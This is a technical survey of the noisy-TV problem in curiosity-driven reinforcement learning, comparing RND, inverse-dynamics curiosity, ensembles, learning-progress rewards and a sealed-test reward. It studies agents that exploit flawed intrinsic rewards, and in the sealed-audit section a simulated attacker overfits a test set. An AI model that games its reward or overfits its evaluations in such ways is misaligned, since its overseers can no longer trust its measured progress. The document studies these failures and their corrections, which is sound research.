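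The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Without a curiosity reward, the agent never found the goal, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

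The experiments used two ways of encoding the images, and in both the curiosity reward was the error in predicting the encoded next image. One encoding, random features, passed each image through a network with fixed random weights. The other, inverse-dynamics features, came from a network trained to identify which action the agent had taken. The television drastically slowed learning with both encodings, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

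Burda and colleagues show the slowdown as learning curves and do not explain the recoveries. The agents may have recovered because they also earned a reward at the goal, which might come to outweigh the television if an agent happened to reach it often enough. An agent with only the curiosity reward could not escape this way. In this experiment, the television delayed the agents a great deal but did not always hold them permanently.

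Randomness in the controls can trap a curious agent in the same way in an ordinary game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring rooms, researchers often make the console repeat the player's last action at random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent rewarded for prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. Crossing replaces the whole picture, much as the hidden coin does on the 100-pixel screen. This agent averaged 400 points, while the same learning algorithm with no exploration bonus averaged 2,497.

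Jarrett and colleagues also tested a prediction-error agent called BYOL-Explore in this game. It explores well when the controls are reliable, but it stopped making progress almost immediately when the researchers added random repeats and left out the game's score.

### Noise in the surroundings and noise on demand

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish state noise from action-triggered noise. State noise is already there, like a television someone left on. Action-triggered noise appears when the agent does something, such as pressing a button on a remote control. The television in the nine-room maze produced action-triggered noise.

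The difference matters for inverse-dynamics curiosity, the method that revived the field. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) train a network to encode each image as a short list of numbers, its features. A second network receives the features of two successive images and predicts which action came between them. The two networks train together to improve its predictions of the action. A third network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the curiosity reward.

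Suppose a television changes between ten channels by itself. Knowing the channel doesn't help the guessing network work out what the agent did, so there is no reason for the features to include it. If all ten channels have the same features, the changes produce no prediction error and therefore no reward. Pathak and colleagues expected this to make their agent robust to distracting objects and changes in lighting.

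Now suppose the channel changes only when the agent presses a button, which picks one of the ten at random. To tell a press from standing still, the guessing network has to compare the channels before and after, so the features must distinguish between them. If the features are ten numbers, 1 for the current channel and 0 for the others, the best prediction after a press is 0.1 for each number. The expected squared error is then 0.9 however long the agent trains, because it can't predict which channel will come up.

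If noise appears only after a particular action, a single feature marking the picture as noise would be enough to identify the action, and the agent could predict that feature perfectly. Training doesn't require the network to encode any other details of the noise, but it doesn't penalise the network for keeping them either, so they can remain in the features and continue to generate curiosity reward.

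Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this case in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. They added an action that replaced the next game frame with random photographs, and they trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone. Inverse-dynamics curiosity worked well in the original games but not with the added action.

Hou and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. They then added a control that, when set above zero, froze the car and returned random readings. With inverse-dynamics features, this reduced the share of bins visited from 90.9% to 12.8%. Some of this loss would occur without any attraction to noise, since an agent that set the control at random would freeze the car about half the time. The comparison does not show how much, because it does not include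 an agent without curiosity.

The Atari game *Bank Heist* can trap a curious agent even when researchers add no noise to it. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. The player can also drop dynamite, whose explosion is hard to predict. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the car covered much less of the maze.

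### Random network distillation

A different way round the problem is to predict something that contains no randomness. This is the idea behind random network distillation, or RND, which Burda and colleagues introduced in the paper that also describes the agent stuck between two rooms. One network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers, $g(x)$. Another network, the predictor, trains on the observations that the agent collects and tries to produce the same list, $\hat{g}(x)$. The reward is

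$$r(x) = \|\hat{g}(x) - g(x)\|^2.$$

The RND predictor receives the observation after it has occurred and only has to match the target's output, so the agent no longer has to predict what will happen next. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two pictures appears. A dynamics model can never predict which one, but the RND predictor soon learns the target's output for both, so the reward falls towards zero.

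Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that cannot fit the answer, and training that fails to find the best fit. They argue that RND avoids errors from randomness because the target's output is fixed for each observation, and avoids errors from an inadequate model if the predictor can represent the target. The remaining error should mostly reflect a lack of similar data, which an exploration reward is supposed to detect.

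One test of random network distillation (RND) used images of handwritten digits. The predictor trained mainly on zeros and a varying number of images of one other digit. The more images of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the agent's actions sometimes repeated at random, RND averaged 8,152 points, about twenty times as many as the agent that predicted the next observation.

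Static has far more possible outcomes than a coin toss. The 100-pixel screen can show $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, different pictures. An agent that saw a billion new ones every second would need about 40 trillion years to see them all. In practice, every picture is new, so the predictor can do well only if it generalises from the pictures it has already seen.

RND relies on the predictor not generalising too well. If the target were just a weighted sum of the pixels, 100 suitably different pictures would be enough to determine all the weights. The predictor would then be right about every picture, and the reward would vanish for unexplored rooms as well as for static. When the target is a neural network, a predictor trained on some pictures still makes errors on others that look different, so the agent is rewarded for new pictures of static as well as for new rooms.

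The attraction therefore persists for a different reason than in ordinary prediction-error curiosity. The target network never changes, so a capable enough predictor could in principle learn its output for static and bring the reward to zero. The agent may not reach that point in a realistic amount of training, and along the way it would learn only how one random network responds to static.

### How RND behaves when the noise is fresh

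Jarrett and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in one small maze. The agent received no external reward. It saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and had to get past four blocks to explore the rest of the maze. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore seldom got beyond the first two, but RND still explored the whole maze. The blocks had few possible positions, so the RND predictor could become familiar with them.

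RND did worse when a layer of random pixels covered each frame with probability 0.25, and much worse still when the pixels appeared only after the agent chose to do nothing. The first test left three quarters of the frames clear whatever the agent did. In the second, an agent attracted to the noise could cover every frame by repeatedly doing nothing, and BYOL-Explore did this endlessly.

In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) put an agent in a 3D maze with a red box that gave a reward of 1. At any moment the agent could watch television instead of moving, and each time it did, it saw a new image of white noise. They compared the intrinsic reward at seven moments of an episode: two with noise, three facing ordinary walls and two in sight of the box. RND gave its highest rewards for the noise.

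An agent without any curiosity reward reached an average return of about 0.85 in this maze. RND did worse, so its curiosity reward was a handicap here. Adding a memory designed to make repeated surprises less rewarding improved RND's return by around 25%, to about 0.9, which implies that RND alone reached roughly 0.7. The agent could find the box without curiosity, so the result doesn't show that RND would also be a handicap in a maze where an agent without curiosity finds nothing.

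RND also failed in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' versions of *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. They suggest that it remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new states, which fits its success with the moving blocks. In the car simulation, Hou and colleagues found that RND's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, a smaller fall than with inverse-dynamics features but from a much lower starting point. The noise there was only two numbers, so it was probably easier for the predictor to learn than an image would have been.

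### Does the television meet the conditions for harm?

The false reward differs between states, since the screen gives a reward of 25 and a fully learned room gives none. The agent can also reach this reward, especially easily if it can produce noise on demand, because it can do so from anywhere, while a flickering wall has an effect only where the agent can see it. Hou and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in a 3D maze with three rooms. Agents using established curiosity methods explored less when a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and least when the idle action brought up a random photograph.

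For ordinary prediction error, the false reward also persists on the agent's own data. With unlimited visits, the reward at the screen converges to $J_\infty = 25$, although the information gain there is $J = 0$. Squared error and information gain have different units, so the 25 depends on the scale of the pixels, but no scale makes it zero. For RND, $J_\infty$ could be zero at the same screen, and the error persists only because training ends before the predictor has learned enough.

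The remaining condition is that the true objective stagnates or falls. None of these experiments measured information gain directly, but several counted the places an agent had visited. Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted them in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Without this action, a prediction-error agent visited more states than an agent with no curiosity, but adding the action greatly reduced the number of states it visited. An agent may visit a new state without learning anything there, but it cannot learn about other states if it stays in one place.

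Game scores are weaker evidence, because the same kind of trap accompanied a high score in one experiment and a low score in another. In *Bank Heist*, the trap raised the score of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' inverse-dynamics agent while its exploration declined. Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by the score in the same game, and BYOL-Explore scored far below a version of itself designed to ignore noise.

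Part of the problem is that the reward uses surprise as a proxy for learning. An agent that knew the exact probability of every pixel would still be surprised by each new picture of static, but would learn nothing from it about how the screen works. Better predictions cannot fix this, so the reward has to change, for example by subtracting an estimate of the noise. If surprise itself were the agent's true objective, staying at the television would not be an error.

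## Do corrected curiosity rewards stop paying for errors?

If an agent knew how much of its prediction error came from noise, it could subtract that amount and be rewarded only for the part that it can learn. It doesn't know, so every correction adds a second estimate. Suppose the noise at a state has variance $v$, the agent estimates it as $\hat{v}$, and the reward is the squared prediction error minus $\hat{v}$. The average reward is then

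$$\|m(s,a) - f(s,a)\|^2 + (v - \hat{v}).$$

Noise still attracts the agent when $\hat{v}$ is too low. If $\hat{v}$ is too high, the reward understates what the agent could learn in a place, so the agent may leave too early or never go there.

On the 100-pixel screen of static, $v$ is 25. If the agent estimates it as 20, the screen still gives a reward of 5 on every visit, forever. The agent still ends up preferring the screen, but only after twenty visits to the learnable room instead of five, when 12% of the room's error remains instead of 59%. Overestimating noise can do as much harm. If the agent estimates the screen's noise exactly but believes that the noiseless room has a noise of 5, the room's reward also falls below the screen's after twenty visits.

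### Subtracting predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network with two outputs. One output predicts the next observation and the other predicts a variance $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$ for each of its $D$ values, such as pixels. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s'_j - \hat{s}'_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}_j^2\Big],$$

where $\eta$ sets how much of the predicted noise the agent subtracts. Nobody tells the network the true variance. It learns one by minimising, for each value,

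$$\frac{(s'_j - \hat{s}'_j)^2}{2\hat{\sigma}_j^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}_j^2.$$

Predicting a larger variance shrinks the error term in the loss but increases the logarithmic term. For an average squared error of $e^2$, the loss is lowest when $\hat{\sigma}_j^2 = e^2/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the network learns a variance of 0.25 for each pixel of static, which cancels the prediction error when $\eta = 1$.

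This calculation also shows a weakness, because the best predicted variance depends on the whole error at that moment, including the part that comes from ignorance. If the variance output adapts faster than the prediction, the agent subtracts errors that more data would have removed. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will subtract only noise, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones a curious agent most needs to judge.

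Their settings suggest that the method sometimes penalizes the agent for watching noise instead of just giving it no reward. In the video games they used $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, so a pixel of static with a correctly learned variance gives a reward of $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$. In the grid worlds they used $\lambda = 0.1$, which makes the best predicted variance ten times the squared error, and they replaced negative rewards with zero. Part of the method's robustness may therefore come from an aversion to noise instead of an accurate estimate of it.

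The method worked well in the experiments. In the grid worlds, adding the noisy action barely changed the number of states the agent visited. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the agent outscored the others when the noisy action was available, but RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better when it wasn't. In *Bank Heist*, the agent drove its getaway car through more of the maze but scored poorly.

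Hou and colleagues got a worse result from the same method in their simulated car. The car visited 33.0% of the bins without noise and 13.2% with it. They were testing the method as a rival to their own and may have tuned it less carefully. They also repeated a test with images of handwritten digits in which a 0 always leads to the same 0 and a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 400 training steps. Before that, the random transitions had higher rewards, so an agent would have preferred them.

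### Ensemble disagreement

Instead of estimating the noise, an agent can train several models $f_1, \dots, f_K$ and use the variance of their predictions as its reward:

$$r(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}_i\big[f_i(s,a)\big].$$

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains why this helps with noise. Models that train on the same random observations all come to predict the same average, so their disagreement fades even though each keeps making large errors. On the screen of static, every model ends up predicting 0.5 for every pixel.

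The disagreement takes time to fade. If each model predicted the average of its own $n$ pictures, the variance would be $0.25/n$ per pixel, or $25/n$ for the screen. That is 25 after one picture and 0.25 after a hundred. Some of this early reward is justified, because an agent that doesn't yet know that each pixel is a fair coin learns a little about its probability from each picture. This information gain also falls roughly as $1/n$.

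In Hou and colleagues' car simulation, an ensemble visited 91.2% of the bins without noise, more than any other method. Adding noise reduced its coverage by about a third, to 61.0%. Inverse-dynamics curiosity had almost as much coverage without noise but lost 86% of it when noise was added.

The remaining weakness is that models can agree and all be wrong. Networks that share an architecture and training data may make the same guess about a place none of them has seen, which makes the reward there close to zero. Furutanpey and Dustdar found an extreme case in an ensemble that predicted future returns instead of next observations. Its members trained on shared targets and became so similar that the variance between them was around $10^{-7}$, which understated the information gain. They based the reward on visit counts instead. Like other underestimates, this one can persist because it keeps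 the agent away from the places it undervalues.

An ensemble also takes more compute to train than a single model. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) give this as a reason for seeking a correction that needs only one model in *Curiosity-Critic*.

### Learning progress

Hou and colleagues reward an agent for improvement in its model. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the model at intervals. Let $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ be the logarithm of the mean squared error that the current version makes on a new observation. A second network, the error model $g$, learns from recorded errors how large the previous version's log error would typically have been for the same observation and action. The reward is the difference,

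$$r = g(o,a) - \varepsilon^{(\tau)}.$$

On the screen of static, once both versions have learned what they can, each has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the reward is zero. No one has to estimate the noise separately, because it affects both terms equally.

In the test with digits, the rewards for random and predictable transitions both reached zero after about 150 steps. In the three-room maze, the agent reached an average of 1,347.6 of the 2,176 places across the conditions with and without noise, 7.6% more than the next best method. In the car simulation, noise reduced its coverage only from 76.5% to 67.0%. But its lead over the ensemble with noise was small compared with the variation between the five runs, which had standard deviations of 14.6 and 5.0 percentage points.

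A side effect of the logarithm is that the agent can get as much reward for refining a nearly perfect prediction as for its first improvements. Suppose again that each visit to a room removes 10% of the remaining squared error, and that the model updates after each visit. The reward is then $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$ per visit for as long as the error keeps falling at that rate, however small it has become.

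Hou and colleagues prove that the reward, with an exact average in place of $g$, is at least the information gain divided by a constant:

$$r \geq \frac{1}{c}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the new data, and the theorem assumes that the log probability of $D$ under a model falls in proportion to the log of that model's mean squared error, with proportionality constant $c$. The paper describes the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality gives the reward only a lower limit, with no upper limit.

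The reward can be much larger than the information gain. Suppose $c = 1$ and the agent considers two models equally likely. On the new data, one model's squared error is about a million ($2^{20}$) times larger than the other's. The agent now knows which model is better, so it has gained 1 bit. The average log error under its old beliefs was halfway between the two models' log errors, which is 10 bits above the better model's, so the reward is 10. The theorem also guarantees that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, so the agent gets no reward for watching static it already understands. But it may still rank two learnable places incorrectly.

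*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards computed from the predictions of an in-context learner, a sequence model that adapts to an environment by reading the history so far, without changing its weights. One of these rewards measures how much better the model predicts later observations when it has seen the current one than when it hasn't.

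They prove that the average of this reward equals the information gain, plus an excess that comes from the link between successive observations, minus a remainder that shrinks to zero as the history grows. The excess can persist after the agent has nothing left to learn. For example, suppose a lamp switches on or off with probability 0.1 at each step, and an agent knows this rule exactly. Seeing the lamp now lowers the agent's uncertainty about the lamp's next state from 0.68 to 0.47 bits, so the agent still earns 0.21 bits of reward per step.

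Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no reward computed from finitely many such predictions equals the information gain on average in every environment. In experiments where an action's result doesn't depend on the current state, the excess disappears, and the reward approaches the information gain as the history gets longer.

### Curiosity-Critic in a half-noisy world

Bhaskara and Wang start from a different goal, to reduce the model's total error on everything the agent has visited. Suppose the agent visits a transition at time $t$. Each later update changes the error on it, and the improvements add up to the error at the time of the visit minus the error of the final model, because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Without discounting, the total improvement over $T$ steps is

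$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{T+1})\big],$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model at time $t$ and $e_t(\theta)$ is the length of the error vector when model $\theta$ predicts the outcome of the transition visited at time $t$. The agent cannot know its final model's error in advance. Bhaskara and Wang therefore train a second network, the critic $\varphi$, to predict the error that remains after each update, and they use the reward

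$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - \varphi_{t+1}(s_t,a_t).$$

Replacing the critic's output with zero turns the reward into ordinary prediction-error curiosity. Replacing it with the error after a single update on the same transition gives one-step learning progress.

The test world is a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half has a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of one pattern. Each cell in the noisy right half shows a new random picture on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves up, down, left or right. Its model receives the cell's row and column and predicts the picture. On the noisy side, the best possible prediction has an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$.

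Bhaskara and Wang ran each method five times for 35,000 steps. They measured the model's average error on the learnable cells and how often the agent was in the learnable half during the final 5,000 steps. They tested two versions of RND, one that received the cell's position and one that received the picture. They also tested three critics: a neural network, a table with a separate running average for each cell, and an ideal critic that was given the true noise level.

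| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Late visits to learnable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |
| RND on the picture | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| RND on the position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Critic, table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Ideal critic | 1.736 | 95.3% |

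The agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Its model's error there was 7.114, slightly worse than the 7.07 from predicting 0.5 for every pixel. The neural critic did best among the methods without privileged information and was also the fastest. Its model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the position and 34,400 for one-step progress.

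The share of late visits to the learnable half doesn't explain the ranking by itself. The agent with the table critic spent about as little time there as the agent rewarded for one-step progress, but its model's error was about a third lower. The agent rewarded using visit counts made more late visits there than the randomly moving agent, yet its model had more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute that higher error to time spent on noisy cells, but the randomly moving agent spent more of its late steps on those cells. The timing of the visits and their spread over the 450 cells probably mattered too.

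One-step progress kept rewarding the agent on noisy cells. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its variability, since a single update can reduce the error a lot on any cell. The reward is also systematically too high on noise, because the method measures the error before and after training on the same picture, and training moves the prediction towards that picture even when the picture is random. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for every pixel and one update moves it a tenth of the way towards the picture. The error on that picture falls from 7.07 to 6.36, for a reward of 0.71. The error on the next random picture rises to 7.11 on average, so the agent was rewarded for an update that made its model slightly worse.

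The critic trains on the same post-update errors, so it has the same bias. If it predicted them perfectly on average, its reward would, before Bhaskara and Wang replaced negative values with zero, have the same mean as one-step progress. The improvement must therefore come from replacing those values or from differences between the critic's predictions and the average errors. The neural critic, for example, generalises between cells in the same row or column. It came within 5% of the true noise level on the noisy half after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the other half.

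Bhaskara and Wang point out that the agent corrects some of the critic's mistakes. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent returns, and each visit provides data that raises the estimate. If the critic overestimates the noise in a learnable cell, the agent isn't drawn back to collect the data that would lower the estimate. Random moves can still take it there sometimes, and the agent in this experiment moved at random 30% of the time.

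The result comes from one small grid without obstacles, where even random moves led to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles and learned features because they wanted to compare rewards on the same model. The experiment shows that a learned noise estimate can beat uncorrected prediction error and one-step progress in this setting, but it doesn't show whether the estimate beats other corrections.

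### Signed progress on a sealed test set

All the corrections so far measure errors on observations that the agent selected. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measure the improvement on a fixed test set instead. The agent cannot choose, change or inspect the examples in it, which is why they call it sealed. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the distribution from which the test examples come. The reward after each update is the fall in this loss,

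$$r_t = L(\theta_{t-1}) - L(\theta_t),$$

and it is negative if the loss rises. Over $T$ updates the rewards add up to

$$\big(L(\theta_0) - L(\theta_1)\big) + \big(L(\theta_1) - L(\theta_2)\big) + \dots + \big(L(\theta_{T-1}) - L(\theta_T)\big) = L(\theta_0) - L(\theta_T).$$

Every intermediate loss cancels, so the total reward equals the starting loss minus the final loss. If the loss cannot fall below some minimum, no policy can collect more than the starting loss minus that minimum, however long it runs.

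In practice the test set has a finite number of examples, $n$, and the agent receives the fall in its average loss on those examples, $\hat{L}_n(\theta)$. Suppose $\hat{L}_n$ differs from $L$ by at most $\Delta$ for every model that the agent could reach. The rewards still cancel, which leaves only the first and last models:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{r}_t = \hat{L}_n(\theta_0) - \hat{L}_n(\theta_T) \;\leq\; \big(L(\theta_0) + \Delta\big) - \big(L(\theta_T) - \Delta\big) = L(\theta_0) - L(\theta_T) + 2\Delta.$$

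The false reward is therefore at most $2\Delta$ in total, not per step. If the agent chooses among $N$ models fixed in advance and the loss on one example lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of test examples,

$$\Delta \leq R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 8,000 models, a maximum loss of 4.6, 200 test examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $2\Delta = 1.64$. With 20,000 test examples, it gives 0.16. Mittal and Gupta found that the measured deviation fell with test set size $n$ as $n^{-0.527}$, close to the predicted $n^{-0.5}$.

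Noise in the test set can't provide reward forever either. When the loss is a negative log probability, training can lower the average loss only by bringing the model closer to the true distribution, so the average loss can't fall below the entropy of the answer. Suppose the test set consists of pictures of the 100-pixel static, and the model starts by giving each pixel a 90% chance of being white. Its average loss is about 174 bits, and the minimum is 100. The agent can earn at most about 74 bits by learning that each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, however long it watches.

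### How the guarantee fails

Rewards for forgetting and relearning cancel only if the agent can receive negative rewards. Suppose a model's loss alternates between 1 and 2. With signed rewards, the agent receives $-1$ when the model forgets and $+1$ when it relearns, for a total of zero. If the designer clips negative rewards to zero, the agent receives 1 in every cycle even though the model makes no progress. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, clipped rewards added up to 1.417 on average while the model became slightly worse, with a signed total of $-0.072$.

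The guarantee also requires measuring progress on the same test throughout. If the agent measures progress on data that it chooses itself, the loss after one update and the loss before the next are measured on different data, so they don't cancel. The agent can then keep improving on whatever it is looking at while forgetting the rest. Progress measured this way totalled 29 to 30 in two of the experiment's settings, while the improvement on the sealed test was 0.72 to 0.74, about forty times smaller. Learning Progress Monitoring and Curiosity-Critic both measure errors on the agent's own data, so the guarantee doesn't cover either method.

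Memorisation breaks the assumption that $\Delta$ is small. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test set of 24 examples. Its apparent progress was 2.39, but its loss on new examples rose by 1.50, so the false reward was about 3.9.

An agent can overfit a test set even if it sees only its scores on that set. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker who tried up to 8,000 changes to a model and saw how each one scored on a test set of 200 examples. The false progress reached 3.24, about twice the limit of 1.64 calculated above. This doesn't violate the inequality, because that limit applies to 8,000 models fixed in advance. The attacker used earlier scores to choose later changes, so the set of models it could reach was much larger.

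Rounding the scores or releasing them only once stopped the attack by giving out less information. False progress was then zero, compared with 1.37 when each score came from a fresh subsample. A test set of at least 3,200 examples also kept the attack below the limit.

### How much better was the sealed reward?

Mittal and Gupta compared this reward with others on puzzles in which a model transforms one coloured grid into another. There were 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 of pure noise. Over 5,000 training steps, an algorithm chose which family to train on next based on how much reward each had produced. The table shows accuracy on the grids' active cells and the share of training spent on noise, both averaged over 20 runs.

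| Reward or rule | Accuracy | Share spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 | 0% |
| Signed progress on sealed test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Fixed rotation | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The sealed reward had the highest accuracy apart from the rule that knew which puzzles were learnable, but it beat uniform sampling by only 0.011. It also avoided little of the noise. Noise made up 8 of the 32 families, so 25% of the training would be used for it if families were chosen at random, compared with 21.9% under the sealed reward.

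Mittal and Gupta concede that their reward's lead in accuracy is narrow and say the clearer difference is in the time spent on noise. But agents using inverse-dynamics curiosity spent less time on noise than agents using their reward, and had much lower accuracy, below even uniform sampling. Avoiding noise couldn't have helped much in this test, because removing all the noise from uniform sampling raised accuracy by only 0.015. How an agent divided its time among the learnable puzzles must have mattered more.

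The sealed reward also had an advantage over the prediction-error methods because it was computed from held-out examples of the puzzles, while they used only the agent's own errors. The experiment didn't test an agent that moves through an environment. Such an agent would need someone to supply test examples from places it hasn't seen yet, and it would get no reward for discoveries that don't improve its score on those examples. The guarantee limits false reward, but it doesn't ensure that the test set is a good measure of everything worth learning.

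### Limiting the harm to a task

When the agent also has a task, a designer can accept a faulty estimate and limit its influence on what the agent finally does. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, do this with a potential, a number $\phi(h_t)$ for how desirable the agent's history $h_t$ is, including what it has learned. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats that history as part of the state. The intrinsic reward is the discounted change in potential,

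$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $\gamma < 1$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Adding up the discounted rewards over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(h_t) = \gamma^T\phi(h_T) - \phi(h_0).$$

If the potential is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows, and the second is the same however the agent behaves. So the intrinsic reward can change how quickly an agent finds good behaviour, but not which behaviour is best in the long run. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this holds for whole learning algorithms, and that a reward of any other form will favour the wrong algorithm in some environment.

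For an ordinary policy, the potential must meet an extra condition, because training consists of separate episodes and the potential at the end of an episode can depend on the policy. Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that is bounded and never falls during training, such as the number of different states visited so far. Such a potential can rise by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, the best policy for the combined reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best for the task.

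They tested the idea with a car that has to build up speed by driving up one side of a valley before it can reach a goal on the other. When they rewarded the car for its current distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and collect more of this reward. When they instead used the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, as the potential, the car didn't avoid the goal and reached it sooner than it did without an intrinsic reward.

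Lidayan and colleagues also describe how to convert prediction-error curiosity. The potential combines the error of a fixed model at the current state with the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. If the fixed model still has a large error at a television, the agent receives a reward when it arrives there, but it loses that reward when it leaves and, because of discounting, receives a small penalty for every step it stays. The estimate is as wrong as before, but the agent can't collect reward from it indefinitely.

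The guarantee for policies holds only eventually, which can take a long time. If the potential counts different pictures, the 100-pixel screen can raise it about $10^{30}$ times, so the agent may chase new pictures throughout any realistic training run. An agent without a task gets no protection, because its discounted intrinsic rewards add up to the same total for every policy, whether or not the potential is accurate.

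## When is an estimate of mutual information too high or too low?

A television showing static should not attract an agent that seeks control instead of surprise. The agent's actions have no effect on the pixels, so the true mutual information between them is zero. But an estimate may not be zero, and the direction of the error depends on the method. Estimates from counts tend to be too high where outcomes are random, while estimates from a trained network can be too high or too low.

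### False control from counting

The counting estimate puts observed frequencies into the formula $I(A;S') = H(A) + H(S') - H(A,S')$. The frequencies are right on average, but *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) points out that mutual information is not a linear function of them, so the estimate is biased.

A short calculation gives the size of the bias. In $N$ samples, the frequency of an outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The function $-p \ln p$ curves downwards with second derivative $-1/p$, so random variation in the frequency lowers its average by about half the variance times $1/p$, which is $(1-p)/2N$. Adding this up over $m$ possible outcomes gives $(m-1)/2N$ nats, the amount by which counting underestimates an entropy. The joint entropy $H(A,S')$ has the most outcomes and therefore the largest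 error. Since the formula subtracts it, the mutual information comes out too high by

$$\frac{(|A||S|-1) - (|A|-1) - (|S|-1)}{2N \ln 2} = \frac{(|A|-1)(|S|-1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent has four actions with no effect and sees one of 16 equally likely outcomes each time. After 200 samples, the formula gives an upward bias of $3 \times 15 / (400 \times 0.693) \approx 0.16$ bits. In a dead end where every action leads to the same observation, $|S| = 1$ and the bias is zero. The agent has no control in either place, but the estimate is higher for the noisy one.

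The formula is the first term of a series in $1/N$, and it is accurate when every pair of action and outcome occurs many times. In this example each pair occurs only about three times, and an exact calculation with 50 trials of each action gives 0.18 bits instead of the formula's 0.16. With one trial of each action, the formula would give 8.1 bits, which is impossible because four actions can't carry more than 2 bits. The formula also assumes that every action can lead to every outcome. If each action has one certain outcome and the agent tries all four equally often, counting gives exactly the right answer.

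Because the bias is roughly proportional to $1/N$, it can be estimated and removed. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend splitting the data into equal parts and repeating the estimate on each. In the example, two halves of 100 samples would each average about 0.32 bits, compared with 0.16 for the whole. A straight line through these values, plotted against the number of parts, reaches zero bits at zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If the points lie on a curve, the researchers advise against giving an estimate.

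### Lower bounds from a discriminator

Counting doesn't work when the agent never sees the same state twice. Mohamed and Rezende's method instead trains a discriminator $q(a \mid s')$ to guess the action from its result. It relies on an inequality that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives this inequality along with several related ones.

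For a fixed starting state, the mutual information is $H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(a \mid s')]$, where $p(a \mid s')$ is the true probability that action $a$ produced state $s'$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(a \mid s')$ inside the logarithm gives

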